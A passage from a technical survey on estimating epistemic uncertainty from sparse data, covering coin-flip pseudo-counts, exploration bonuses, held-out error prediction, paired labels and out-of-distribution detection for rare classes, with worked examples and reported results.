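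A simpler approach divides the inputs into cells and counts the examples in each. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one method that uses hash codes and another that uses a regular grid. According to the paper, a grid needs an enormous number of cells in high dimensions and often puts neighbouring points in different cells.

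### Coin flips instead of zeros

The method of Lobel and colleagues, the Coin Flip Network, needs neither a density model nor cells. It gives every training example its own vector of $d$ random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains a network $f$ to predict this vector from the input. Nothing about the input helps to predict the flips. For $n$ identical inputs, the output with the lowest squared error is therefore the average of their $n$ vectors. The score is the mean squared output,

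$$s(x)=\frac1d\lVert f(x)\rVert^2.$$

To see what this measures, take a single coordinate, with flips $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and average $z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[z^2]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbb{E}[c_ic_j].$$

If $i=j$, the product $c_ic_j$ is always 1. If $i\ne j$, the flips are independent, so the product averages zero. Only $n$ of the $n^2$ terms remain, so $\mathbb{E}[z^2]=n/n^2=1/n$. The expected score is 0.001 at A and 0.25 at B. With 100 times the data at B, its expected score falls to 0.0025.

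A single coordinate would be unreliable, because four flips average zero 37.5% of the time, and B would then look as if it had infinitely many examples. Lobel and colleagues use 20 flips per example, which gives B's score a standard deviation of about 0.07 around 0.25. They also prove that coin flips give a more precise estimate than any other random targets with mean 0 and variance 1.

In region C, where inputs are very different from the training data, the network's output tends to be close to zero, as it would be for an enormous count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a fixed random network, as Osband and colleagues did for ensembles, and scale it to have a mean square of 1. Training cancels this random prior at A and B but not at C, where the score is about 1.

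A region with one example also scores exactly 1, because the square of a single flip is 1. The method thus can't distinguish one example from none. This hardly matters in exploration, where the system scores states that it is visiting, but it matters more for a detector. One remedy is a penalty on the trainable part of the network. In a one-layer network with a penalty of weight 1, the expected score becomes

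$$\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is the variance from Bayesian linear regression with noise variance 1. The result is no coincidence. The method then has the same ingredients as Osband and colleagues' exact posterior samples (a random prior, noisy targets and a penalty), with the real labels left out.

| Expected score, one-layer network | Region A | Region B | Region C | B with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
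| Targets of zero, random prior | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flips, no prior | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Coin flips, random prior | 0.001 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Coin flips, random prior and penalty | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0025 |

The first and third rows differ only in their targets. When the targets are zero, the trainable part must cancel the fixed random network on every training example, which amounts to random network distillation (RND) with the sign reversed. The scores match those of a single orthonormal certificate, which also has a target of zero. When the targets are random signs, the scores measure the count again.

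Lobel and colleagues made the same comparison in an experiment. With targets of zero, many states the system had visited once still had high scores, but those it had visited more than once had scores near zero. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts from RND instead and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its target on each visit. After $n$ visits, a fully trained predictor has an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2/n$ from the noise-free target. If $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary RND and the dependence on $n$ disappears.

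Earlier methods often didn't preserve the count because their training loss was an average over the dataset. Training on coin flips without a penalty avoids this problem because dividing the whole loss by a constant doesn't change which output minimises it. But each example must keep the same flips throughout training, like the noisy labels in Osband and colleagues' ensembles.

For inputs that match no training example exactly, the linear case is informative. Lobel and colleagues show that a linear Coin Flip Network without a prior has an expected score of

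$$x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x,$$

which is the formula from Bayesian linear regression without the prior's contribution. An input halfway between the directions of A and B gets the average of 0.001 and 0.25, or about 0.126. That corresponds to a pseudo-count of 8, so the sparse direction dominates.

### How accurate the counts are

Lobel and colleagues tested the counts in a simulated world of 42 by 42 squares, which the system saw only as images. They recorded the true number of visits $n$ to each square and, after 100,000 steps, compared $1/\sqrt n$ with the square root of the network's score. The Coin Flip Network predicted $1/\sqrt n$ accurately. Pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, a density model for images, gave states visited once the same value as states visited 25 times. RND followed the trend better than PixelCNN, but with much more scatter than the Coin Flip Network. The RND score also fell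 faster than $1/\sqrt n$ at high counts. This is plausible because early stopping makes the RND error in a one-layer network fall exponentially with the count.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated taxi task with about 900 states and in a larger version with about 6,500. However, these tasks suit counting unusually well because identical states produce identical images.

Low counts were the hardest to learn because random training batches seldom include rare states. Without the random prior and a rule for sampling rare states more often, the network was accurate for states with more than five visits but not for rarer ones. Region B, with four examples, would fall in the inaccurate range.

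The network's count also includes only the examples it still trains on. Reinforcement-learning systems often store only recent experiences, and Lobel and colleagues found that when the store is small, familiar states can look new again once their examples have been removed. For the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they stored 20 million examples and reserved 160 GB of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments.

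### Bonuses and penalties of order $1/\sqrt n$

Suppose the three regions are actions and a positive label is a reward of 1. The average reward so far is 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B. Which action should a system choose?

The average of $n$ independent rewards has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the plausible gap between the observed and the true average shrinks at that rate. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that the true average exceeds the observed one by more than

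$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. The same limit applies in the other direction. With $\delta=5\%$, the margin is 0.04 for A and 0.61 for B.

A system that can gather more data should add the margin to the average as a bonus. B then has a value of 1.36 and A has 0.74, so the system tries B. The system benefits if B turns out to be good, and otherwise it finds out that B isn't and the margin shrinks. Lobel and colleagues cite results that a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is near-optimal when one can count states exactly, even if outcomes are very random. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows that the total of such bonuses grows without limit, while the average per step approaches zero. For example, a thousand visits to one state earn a total bonus of about 62, of which the last visit adds 0.03.

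A system that must learn from a fixed dataset can't correct its mistakes in this way, so it should subtract the margin instead. A then has a value of 0.66 and B has 0.14, so the system chooses A. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that use pseudo-counts for such penalties.

A support constraint is a simpler precaution that only forbids actions absent from the data. It rules out C but allows both A and B, so the system chooses B because 0.75 is more than 0.70. The problem grows with the number of sparse actions. Suppose there are 100 actions with four examples each and a true rate of 50%. About six of them will show four positives out of four, and a system with only a support constraint will prefer one of those six to A. With the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty, the value of those six actions is 0.39, so the system still chooses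 A.

If rewards had no randomness, one example would be enough to learn an action's value and the support constraint would suffice, as with the noise-free labels in earlier sections. Lobel and colleagues therefore warn that a $1/\sqrt n$ bonus may be inappropriate in deterministic worlds. In their deterministic grid, the Coin Flip Network explored about as well as RND. Its advantage over RND grew as they replaced more of the system's chosen actions with random ones, both in the grid and in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

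### Counting in language models

Language models almost never produce the same long text twice, which makes counting both more useful and more difficult. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses coin flips in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses where one is better than the other. In each round, the model generates new responses, and a small reward model ranks them against existing ones. The training objective adds a bonus for responses with a low pseudo-count, which is computed from the language model's last hidden state.

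They derive the bonus from a confidence bound for a linear reward model. With one-hot features $\phi$, the relevant expression is

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is again the Bayesian standard deviation, which is 0.45 at B. In this equation $\Sigma$ must be a sum over the data, but Bai and colleagues define it earlier as an average, which would replace the count $N$ with a share of the data.

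On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.2% with the method and 22.2% with similar training without the bonus. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate rose from 33.2% to 35.5%. In the third round, Zephyr's responses became longer and its adjusted win rate fell to 26.9%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus rewards length, since a response can look new merely because it is longer.

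In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reward language models for unfamiliar steps in mathematical reasoning. They add up the estimated variances $1/n$ over all the steps before taking the square root. For 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, this gives 10, which is the correct standard deviation of the total if the errors are independent. Adding up the standard deviations would give 100. Their argument for the variance of $1/n$ assumes random rewards, but the reward for a mathematical answer is usually fixed once the text is complete. Their description of novelty as a practical proxy for uncertainty is easier to defend.

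Visit counts can also guide a search for solutions. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial solutions and chooses which branch to extend based on each branch's estimated value plus a bonus that is larger for branches with fewer visits. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that two differently worded versions of the same strategy get separate counts, so the search keeps rewarding an idea it has already explored. They replace the visit counts with coin-flip pseudo-counts.

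On five sets of competition mathematics problems, this raised average accuracy from 27.8% to 32.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 62.1% to 66.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Part of the gain comes from better training data. Changing only the counts in the final search, with the trained model kept fixed, improved accuracy by 3.8 and 2.7 percentage points. Gains were smaller on question answering with document search, where the trees contained fewer distinct branches.

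These improvements are good evidence that the scores are useful, but not that they are accurate counts. The coin-flip network is frozen during the final search, so its pseudo-counts measure how familiar a step was during training and don't change with the search's own visits.

### What counts as the same place

Every pseudo-count depends on which inputs are grouped together to share their examples. The three-region example specifies the groups, but in a real network the features determine them. The features may group inputs badly, as in the third section, where the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats. A Coin Flip Network also counts a thousand nearly identical frames from one video as a thousand examples, although they may provide little more information than one frame.

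*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* measured how well its pseudo-counts group related reasoning. The rank correlation between similarity in pseudo-count and similarity in meaning, as measured by a separate text model, was only 0.25 to 0.36. This test is crude because two unrelated strategies can have equal counts. In a more direct test, after 16 training updates on one branch, the pseudo-counts of other branches with the same reasoning pattern rose by 5.5%, while those of branches with a different pattern fell by 3.2%. This result is in the right direction, but the effect is small, and new data could never lower a true count.

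In theory, if every inferior strategy appears in $m$ equivalent versions, counting the versions separately eventually loses about $m$ times as much reward as giving them a shared count. The theorem assumes that all actions in a group have the same reward distribution and that the best action is in a group of its own. If a network wrongly grouped the best strategy with a poor but familiar one, the shared count would shrink the best strategy's bonus before the search had tried it properly.

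The right grouping also depends on how finely the task divides its inputs, as with the rare dog breeds in the third section. A Coin Flip Network doesn't use the task's labels, so it can learn the right level of detail only by using features from a network trained on those labels.

Even a perfect count doesn't measure how well a model fits. After a million tosses, the two indistinguishable coins from the second section would have a score near zero, but the predictions for each coin would still be far off. Detecting such errors requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

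### Predicting the error from held-out data

Lahlou and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the part of the expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), estimates it with a second model. For a fixed training set, the procedure is:

1. Train the main predictor $h$ on the training set.
2. Compute its loss on each example $(x_i',y_i')$ of a separate held-out set.
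3. Train an error predictor $e$ to predict these losses from the inputs.
4. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the loss due to noise:

$$u(x)=e(x)-a(x).$$

The held-out set is essential because a flexible predictor can have very small errors on its own training data. Estimating the noise, $a(x)$, is often the hardest part. If the outcomes have no noise, $a(x)$ is zero. If measurements can be repeated at the same input, as in many laboratory experiments, the variance of the repeats is an estimate of $a(x)$ under squared loss. Otherwise, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)$ to zero and treat the resulting score as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. Region A would then look very uncertain because its labels are noisy.

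In the second section's example, the Gaussian process's uncertainty band misses the true function in the middle of an interval. The second model, the error predictor, learns how the process's predicted variance relates to its squared errors on held-out points. Its estimate is much larger in the middle and indicates where to collect more data.

DEUP's image experiment used CIFAR-10 as training data and photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. It measured the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty and the classifier's actual loss on the OOD images. The correlation was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.378 for DUE, a single-network method whose variance DEUP used as one of its inputs. DEUP and the ensemble had the same AUROC for OOD detection, 0.933. DEUP therefore ranked images by loss better than the ensemble did but was no better at detection, and a correlation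 of 0.426 still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

DEUP also performed well on a practical regression task, predicting how strongly pairs of cancer drugs reinforce each other. Ensembles consistently underestimated their errors, while DEUP's estimates were of the right order of magnitude. Training DEUP with its additional inputs took about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks.

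Suppose DEUP is applied to region B, where the true rate is 50% and the model predicts 75%. Under squared loss, the excess risk is $0.25^2=0.0625$. A held-out positive label gives a loss of 0.0625 and a negative one gives 0.5625, so the expected loss is 0.3125, of which 0.25 is noise. If the held-out set is as large as the training set, it contains about four examples from B. Their average loss has a standard deviation of 0.125, twice the excess risk that DEUP is meant to estimate.

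Reducing that standard deviation to half the excess risk would take 64 held-out examples from B, or about 16,000 held-out examples overall. Training on those 64 examples instead would reduce the excess risk to about 0.004. When data is scarce, it is therefore usually more useful to train on such examples than to hold them out to measure the error.

Two features of DEUP reduce this conflict. In interactive learning, each new example is used first to test the current predictor and then to train it, so no example has to be kept out of training. The error predictor can also take the estimated density and the variance of another model as inputs. It can then learn from held-out examples across many regions like B that errors tend to be large where the density is low. If one retrains both models as the dataset grows, the error predictor can learn that the same density now goes with smaller errors,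 an effect of dataset size that a plain density score doesn't capture. But it still can't distinguish a sparse region where the main model happens to be right from an otherwise similar one where it is wrong.

No held-out example comes from C, so DEUP has to extrapolate there. For the image experiment, Lahlou and colleagues created suitable training data by leaving out whole classes, training a predictor on the others, and recording its errors on the missing ones. How well this works depends on how closely future foreign inputs resemble the missing classes. It isn't guaranteed to work for other kinds of shift.

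### Two labels for every input

To measure the remaining error without a separate noise estimate, Johnson and colleagues collect two independent labels for each input, for example from two people, and train a model to predict both together. If the model matches the true label distribution for an input, the first label contains no further information about the second. So if the model's prediction for the second label changes when it is given the first, the model was missing something about the input.

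Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour, which helps only a student who doesn't know the answer. For a label $y$, the estimated variance of its true probability is

$$\hat V(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x)\,\big(\hat p(y\mid y,x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ is the predicted probability that the second label is $y$ if the first one is.

If an input's true probability of label $y$ is $p$, both labels are $y$ with probability $p^2$. Across a group of inputs that the model can't distinguish, the probability that both labels are $y$ is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$, and the probability that a single label is $y$ is $\mathbb{E}[p]$. Multiplying out the formula therefore gives $\mathbb{E}[p^2]-\mathbb{E}[p]^2$, which is the variance of $p$ within the group.

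For the two coins with heads rates of 90% and 10%, one head raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, because the coin is probably the one with the 90% rate. This gives $0.5\times(0.82-0.5)=0.16$, the correct variance of the heads rate. For a coin known to be fair, one head does not change the probability of a second, so the variance is zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated if and only if it predicts pairs in a calibrated way. Its variance estimate then equals the average squared error of its probabilities, which limits how often individual errors can be large. For example, if the variance estimate is 0.0005, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of the inputs with that estimate.

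They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with more than 50 human labels per image. The many labels give a good estimate of each image's true label distribution, and thus of a model's actual squared error. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the central pixels. All figures are sums over the classes:

| | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
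|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair model, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair model, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The best pair model's predicted error almost exactly matched its actual error in both versions. The ensemble underestimated its error by a factor of nearly four in the easier version and more than ten in the harder one, because its disagreement didn't increase with the difficulty. The pair models also did better when Johnson and colleagues compared predicted and actual errors within 100 groups of images, which matters because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an overall average.

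Another experiment comes closer to testing sparse data. A small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in training than later ones. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, Johnson and colleagues divided the probability it gave a statement by the probability it gave the same statement after seeing it as the first answer. The ratio was 0.09 for "That's spelled S E V E N" and 0.53 for "That's an even number", close to the ideal values of 0.1 and 0.5 for someone who has no idea which of the ten digits is correct. Rejecting statements whose ratio was far from 1 let the model give more answers with fewer false ones than other filters did. The ratio should never exceed 1, but it occasionally reached about 10,000, mostly when the sampled statement was malformed.

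Pairs can also check a model that someone trained in the ordinary way. If $p$ is the true probability of a positive label and $\hat p$ the prediction, then for two independent labels coded as 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)\big]=(p-\hat p)^2.$$

The noise in the two labels cancels on average, so the product of the model's errors on them estimates the excess risk under squared loss without the subtraction that DEUP needs. Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct a model's reported variances, and obtain valid error bounds without assuming a form for the true label distribution. Their demonstration used a million label pairs on a problem with one input variable.

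The main drawback is that the method needs a second label for each input. Most datasets have only one, and in some cases a second is impossible to get, since a patient's illness runs its course only once. If two people share a misconception, their labels don't provide independent information about the truth, and the method then measures how well the model predicts people's answers.

Sparse regions remain difficult. Suppose the four inputs in B have the label pairs (1,1), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). A model that matched these frequencies would predict a positive first label with probability 0.75, and a positive second label after a positive first with probability 2/3. The estimated variance is $0.75\times(2/3-0.75)=-0.06$, but a variance cannot be negative. Johnson and colleagues encountered negative estimates when their models overfitted, and added a penalty to discourage such estimates.

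To give B a sensible value, the model has to learn how much true rates vary across many other sparse regions. Pair prediction can then replace an assumed prior with an estimated one, as long as those regions resemble B. The guarantee holds on average over inputs that the model treats alike, so if the model groups B with A, large errors at B barely affect the average. The guarantee also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover C.

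## Rare classes and unusual inputs in experiments

Experiments on sparse data vary different quantities. Shrinking a whole dataset lowers the local counts but leaves the densities unchanged. Removing examples from only some classes lowers both the counts for those classes and their share of the data. Experiments that pick out the unusual inputs in a fixed dataset compare regions of low density with regions of high density.

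### Long-tailed training data

In a long-tailed dataset, a few common classes have most of the examples and the other classes have few. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested six detection methods on such data in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*. Their main dataset was CIFAR10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 in which the number of training images per class falls exponentially, from 5,000 for airplanes to 50 for trucks. Trucks make up 0.4% of the images, the same share as region B.

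All six methods did worse than on the balanced dataset. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.86 to 0.72. Outlier exposure, a stronger method, also trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on a large set of miscellaneous images. Its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.90.

Wang and colleagues then plotted the features of the network trained with outlier exposure. When the training data were balanced, the OOD images were separate from all ten classes. When the data were long-tailed, the OOD images were still separate from airplanes and automobiles but overlapped heavily with horses and ships, which are among the rare classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that images from classes with few training examples tend to get low-confidence predictions, as OOD images do.

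A short calculation shows how outlier exposure can cause this. Outlier exposure minimises the average loss on familiar images plus $\lambda$ times the average loss on outliers. Where the two kinds of image have the same features, the output that minimises this sum mixes the true label with a uniform guess, and the label's weight is the same $w$ as in Meinke and Hein's method. Suppose 1% of the outliers resemble airplanes and another 1% resemble trucks. With $\lambda=0.5$, the value Wang and colleagues use, the optimal confidence is 99% for an airplane but only 50% for a truck. With balanced classes it would be 96% for both. As in Meinke and Hein's method, more data in the same proportions would not raise the confidence for trucks.

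The experiment varies class frequency, but the local count changes with it. The long-tailed dataset has 99% fewer truck images than the balanced one, and trucks' share of all images falls from 10% to 0.4%. Training on a balanced set with 50 images per class would separate the two effects.

Feng and colleagues note that classifiers also often assign OOD images to the common classes, so a detector has to separate them from both common and rare classes.

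### Training rare classes apart

Wang and colleagues' remedy is PASCL (partial and asymmetric supervised contrastive learning), which adds a further loss to outlier exposure. Let $z(x)$ be a vector that the network computes from an image $x$. For an image from a rare class, the extra loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)}\ln\frac{e^{z(x)^\top z(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(x)}e^{z(x)^\top z(a)/\tau}}.$$

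The set $P(x)$ contains the other images of the same class as $x$, $A(x)$ contains all other rare-class images and the outliers, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose $A(x)$ consists of one outlier and one image of the same class, whose similarity $z(x)^\top z(p)$ is 0.9. If the outlier's similarity is also 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the outlier's similarity to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

The method is "partial" because it applies this loss only to the rarer half of the classes. Common classes and outliers make up most of the training images, so if the loss included all classes, it would mostly train the model to tell those two apart, which is easy. It is "asymmetric" because it pulls images of the same rare class together but doesn't pull the outliers together, since they may have nothing in common.

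A second training stage fits a separate final layer and separate normalisation layers on familiar images only, with a correction for class frequency. The network classifies images with these layers and detects OOD inputs with the original ones.

| | Outlier exposure, AUROC | PASCL, AUROC | Outlier exposure, accuracy | PASCL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 0.898 | 0.910 | 73.8% | 77.1% |
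| CIFAR100-LT | 0.729 | 0.733 | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 0.663 | 0.680 | 37.6% | 45.5% |

PASCL improves detection only slightly. It improves accuracy more, almost entirely in the rare classes. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 36.3% for rare classes and from 54.3% to 54.7% for common ones. About half of the overall accuracy gain on that dataset came from the second stage, which has no effect on detection. The AUROC figures average over all classes, so they don't show how often PASCL still flags rare-class inputs as out-of-distribution.

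Later methods mostly make training more elaborate, for example by adding one or more classes for outliers. *VMF-GOS* (2026) synthesises outliers instead of collecting them. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR10-LT with only a correction for class frequency, and scored images by Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class. This gave an AUROC of 0.465, which is worse than guessing.

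They found two causes. First, 50 trucks are too few to determine a covariance over hundreds of features, a problem that also affects the class Gaussians in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. Second, feature vectors were longer for rare classes, by 13% to 49% in the networks they plotted, so the distance partly reflected class frequency. Scaling every vector to length 1 raised the AUROC to 0.777, and also sharing one covariance among all classes raised it to 0.857. The same scoring method reached 0.889 on a network trained with a version of PASCL without outlier exposure. But on a harder long-tailed dataset of 100 ImageNet classes, the simple classifier reached only 0.635, compared with 0.883 for the PASCL network, so specialised training can still make a large difference.

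The repaired score accepts inputs from rare classes more reliably because it discards almost all information about how many examples each class has, as do other Mahalanobis scores with a shared covariance.

Medical images are a harder test. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, used retinal photographs and images of skin lesions and tissue slides. The most common class had 50 times as many training images as the rarest. They criticise existing methods for "confusing true distributional uncertainty with data scarcity". Their method trains three classifiers with different corrections for class frequency, plus a fourth that separates medical images from everyday photographs.

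On the retinal images, outlier exposure and PASCL classified almost no images from the rarest classes correctly. Average accuracy per class was 21% for PASCL and 51% for MARVEL. MARVEL also detected everyday photographs perfectly, as expected, since it had trained on similar ones. But for retinal diseases missing from the training data, its AUROC was only 0.60, and it accepted 91% of those images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The AUROC for unseen classes was 0.54 on skin lesions and 0.69 on tissue. Like the CIFAR experiments, these experiments vary class frequency and local count together. They show that a detector can get better at classifying rare diseases and still fail to recognise new ones.

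### Rare but known

All these methods treat a high OOD score for a rare class as an error to remove. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that the aim is to tell OOD inputs from familiar ones and to classify rare classes about as accurately as common ones.

Under the formal definitions of epistemic uncertainty, 50 examples should leave more uncertainty than 5,000, unless one already knows that the features determine the label. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. With outlier exposure, the ImageNet-LT classifier correctly classified 21% of the rare-class images and 54% of the common ones. Most of that gap is presumably excess risk, since nothing suggests that the rare classes are inherently so much more ambiguous. PASCL reduces the gap to 18 percentage points, so the network learns something about rare classes. But PASCL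 also directly trains the network to separate rare-class features from those of outliers, much as Kazemi's method directly trains it to give unlabelled images lower certificate scores. If PASCL lowers the out-of-distribution score for rare classes by more than it lowers the error, the score will understate the network's epistemic uncertainty about them.

Detection researchers can reply that a rare class is still a known class. If a system rejects a patient's scan because the disease has few training examples, it withholds a diagnosis it might have got right. These rejections would also repeatedly affect the same groups, such as people with rare conditions or with skin tones that appear in few training images.

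Average results can hide this harm. Wang and colleagues point out that when a detector flags many familiar images, it tends to remove the difficult ones, which makes the classifier look better on the rest. With outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, accuracy was 74% on all familiar images. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, the detector rejected 35% of the familiar images, and accuracy on the rest was 87%.

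This reply is convincing for detection, but even there it depends on where one draws the boundary of OOD and what happens to flagged cases. Wang and colleagues describe a dermatology study by Roy and colleagues that counts all rare conditions as OOD, so flagging them is the goal. Anudeep and Sundaresan want unfamiliar cases to go to a clinician, which could help a patient whose disease the classifier rarely recognises. Flagging the same case does harm if the system simply discards the image.

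Reporting the two judgements separately can avoid the conflict. In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) sort inputs that an uncertainty method has already flagged. Their method labels an input OOD only if the density at its features is lower than at every training example. It checks whether the other inputs lie near a boundary between classes or in a region where the classifier often made mistakes on validation data. In the three-region example, C is labelled OOD, while B just passes as in-distribution but can still count as uncertain. The threshold is fragile because a single strange training image lowers it for every input. Identifying B as error-prone would also require validation examples from B.

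### Unusual inputs and overconfidence

Even a class with plenty of images contains unusual ones. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input as

$$a(x)=-\max_y\ln p(x\mid y),$$

which is high if the input has a low density under every class. They estimate the densities by fitting Gaussians with a shared covariance to the network's features, so the atypicality equals half the Mahalanobis score plus a constant. In their main experiments, they vary density within a fixed, balanced dataset.

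They divided test images into fifths by atypicality and measured the calibration error in each, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among images with similar confidence. The results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet were:

| Calibration error | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
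| One correction for all images | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Correction depends on atypicality | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.031 |

Predictions for atypical images were also less accurate, and more overconfident within the same range of confidence. The usual correction divides all logits by one constant, the temperature. Yuksekgonul and colleagues let the temperature vary with atypicality and add an adjustment for each class, which removes much of the remaining difference between the fifths.

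They also prove that overconfidence grows with atypicality in the simple case of logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and weak true effects. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so the right prediction is always 50%. With $n$ training examples, random errors in the fitted weights give the predicted log-odds at $x$ a standard deviation of about $2\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt n$. If $n$ is 400, the average confidence is about 60% at a distance of 5 from the centre and 68% at a distance of 10. With 1,600 examples, these figures fall to 55% and 60%. Overconfidence therefore depends on both distance and sample size, but a score based on atypicality alone doesn't account for sample size.

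In separate experiments on long-tailed datasets, Yuksekgonul and colleagues varied class frequency instead. The networks were less accurate and more overconfident on rare classes because they predicted common classes too often. This finding and Wang and colleagues' explanation that rare classes get low confidence can both be true, because confidence can be low compared with other classes and still exceed accuracy. For example, a network might classify trucks with 60% confidence and airplanes with 99%, but 60% is still too high if only 30% of such truck predictions are right. Part of the overconfidence also comes from the test sets, in which all classes are equally common. A network that has correctly learned the training frequencies will favour common classes too much on such a test.

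In a case study on skin diseases, the data for fitting the correction contained 1,950 images of the two lightest skin tones but only 555 of the two darkest. Making the correction depend on atypicality improved calibration and accuracy in every group, without using skin-tone labels. The calibration error of the worst-served group fell to 0.072, close to the 0.062 that standard temperature scaling achieved for its best-served group. Fitting a separate temperature for each skin tone worked less well, perhaps because the smaller groups had too few images.

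### Detection from small training sets

The experiments so far make some inputs rarer than others. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) instead shrink the whole dataset while keeping the classes balanced. As in the studies that retrain ensembles on less data, this lowers the local count but keeps density and class frequency fixed.

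They trained networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, setting aside a fifth of each set for validation. The smallest set thus left about 40 training images per digit. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and Raina and Schmah drew 500 versions of the network from that distribution to compute its scores. The foreign images were clothing, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts and characters from many alphabets. Averaged over these four sets, the AUROC was:

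| Score | 500 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary network | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Entropy, Bayesian network | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Mutual information, Bayesian network | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Best Bayesian score | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows a new score that uses nearest neighbours among the logits, averaged over the versions, and accounts for the neighbours' classes. With 500 images, the ordinary network's entropy was worse than guessing. Its AUROC on the characters from many alphabets was 0.15, so it usually scored them as more familiar than actual digits.

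Bayesian averaging thus helped most when data was scarcest. But the Bayesian network's total entropy detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as its mutual information, so the advantage doesn't depend on isolating epistemic uncertainty. A nearest-neighbour score from a single ordinary network was also nearly as good with 500 images.

On CIFAR-10, mutual information did much worse. With 5,000 training images and a network pretrained on ImageNet, its average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the Bayesian network's entropy and 0.90 for the entropy of an ordinary fine-tuned network. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight here and a mixture of two in the MNIST networks. They may be wrong, because the experiments also differ in architecture and pretraining. All versions of the CIFAR-10 network share a prior based on the same pretrained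 weights, and their predictions may differ too little for the same reason as those of de Jong and colleagues' fine-tuned ensembles.

These AUROC figures show that detection improves with more data, but not whether mutual information on familiar digits falls at the right rate.

### Facts seen only once

A fact such as a person's birthday may appear only once in a language model's training text, or not at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a request to DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

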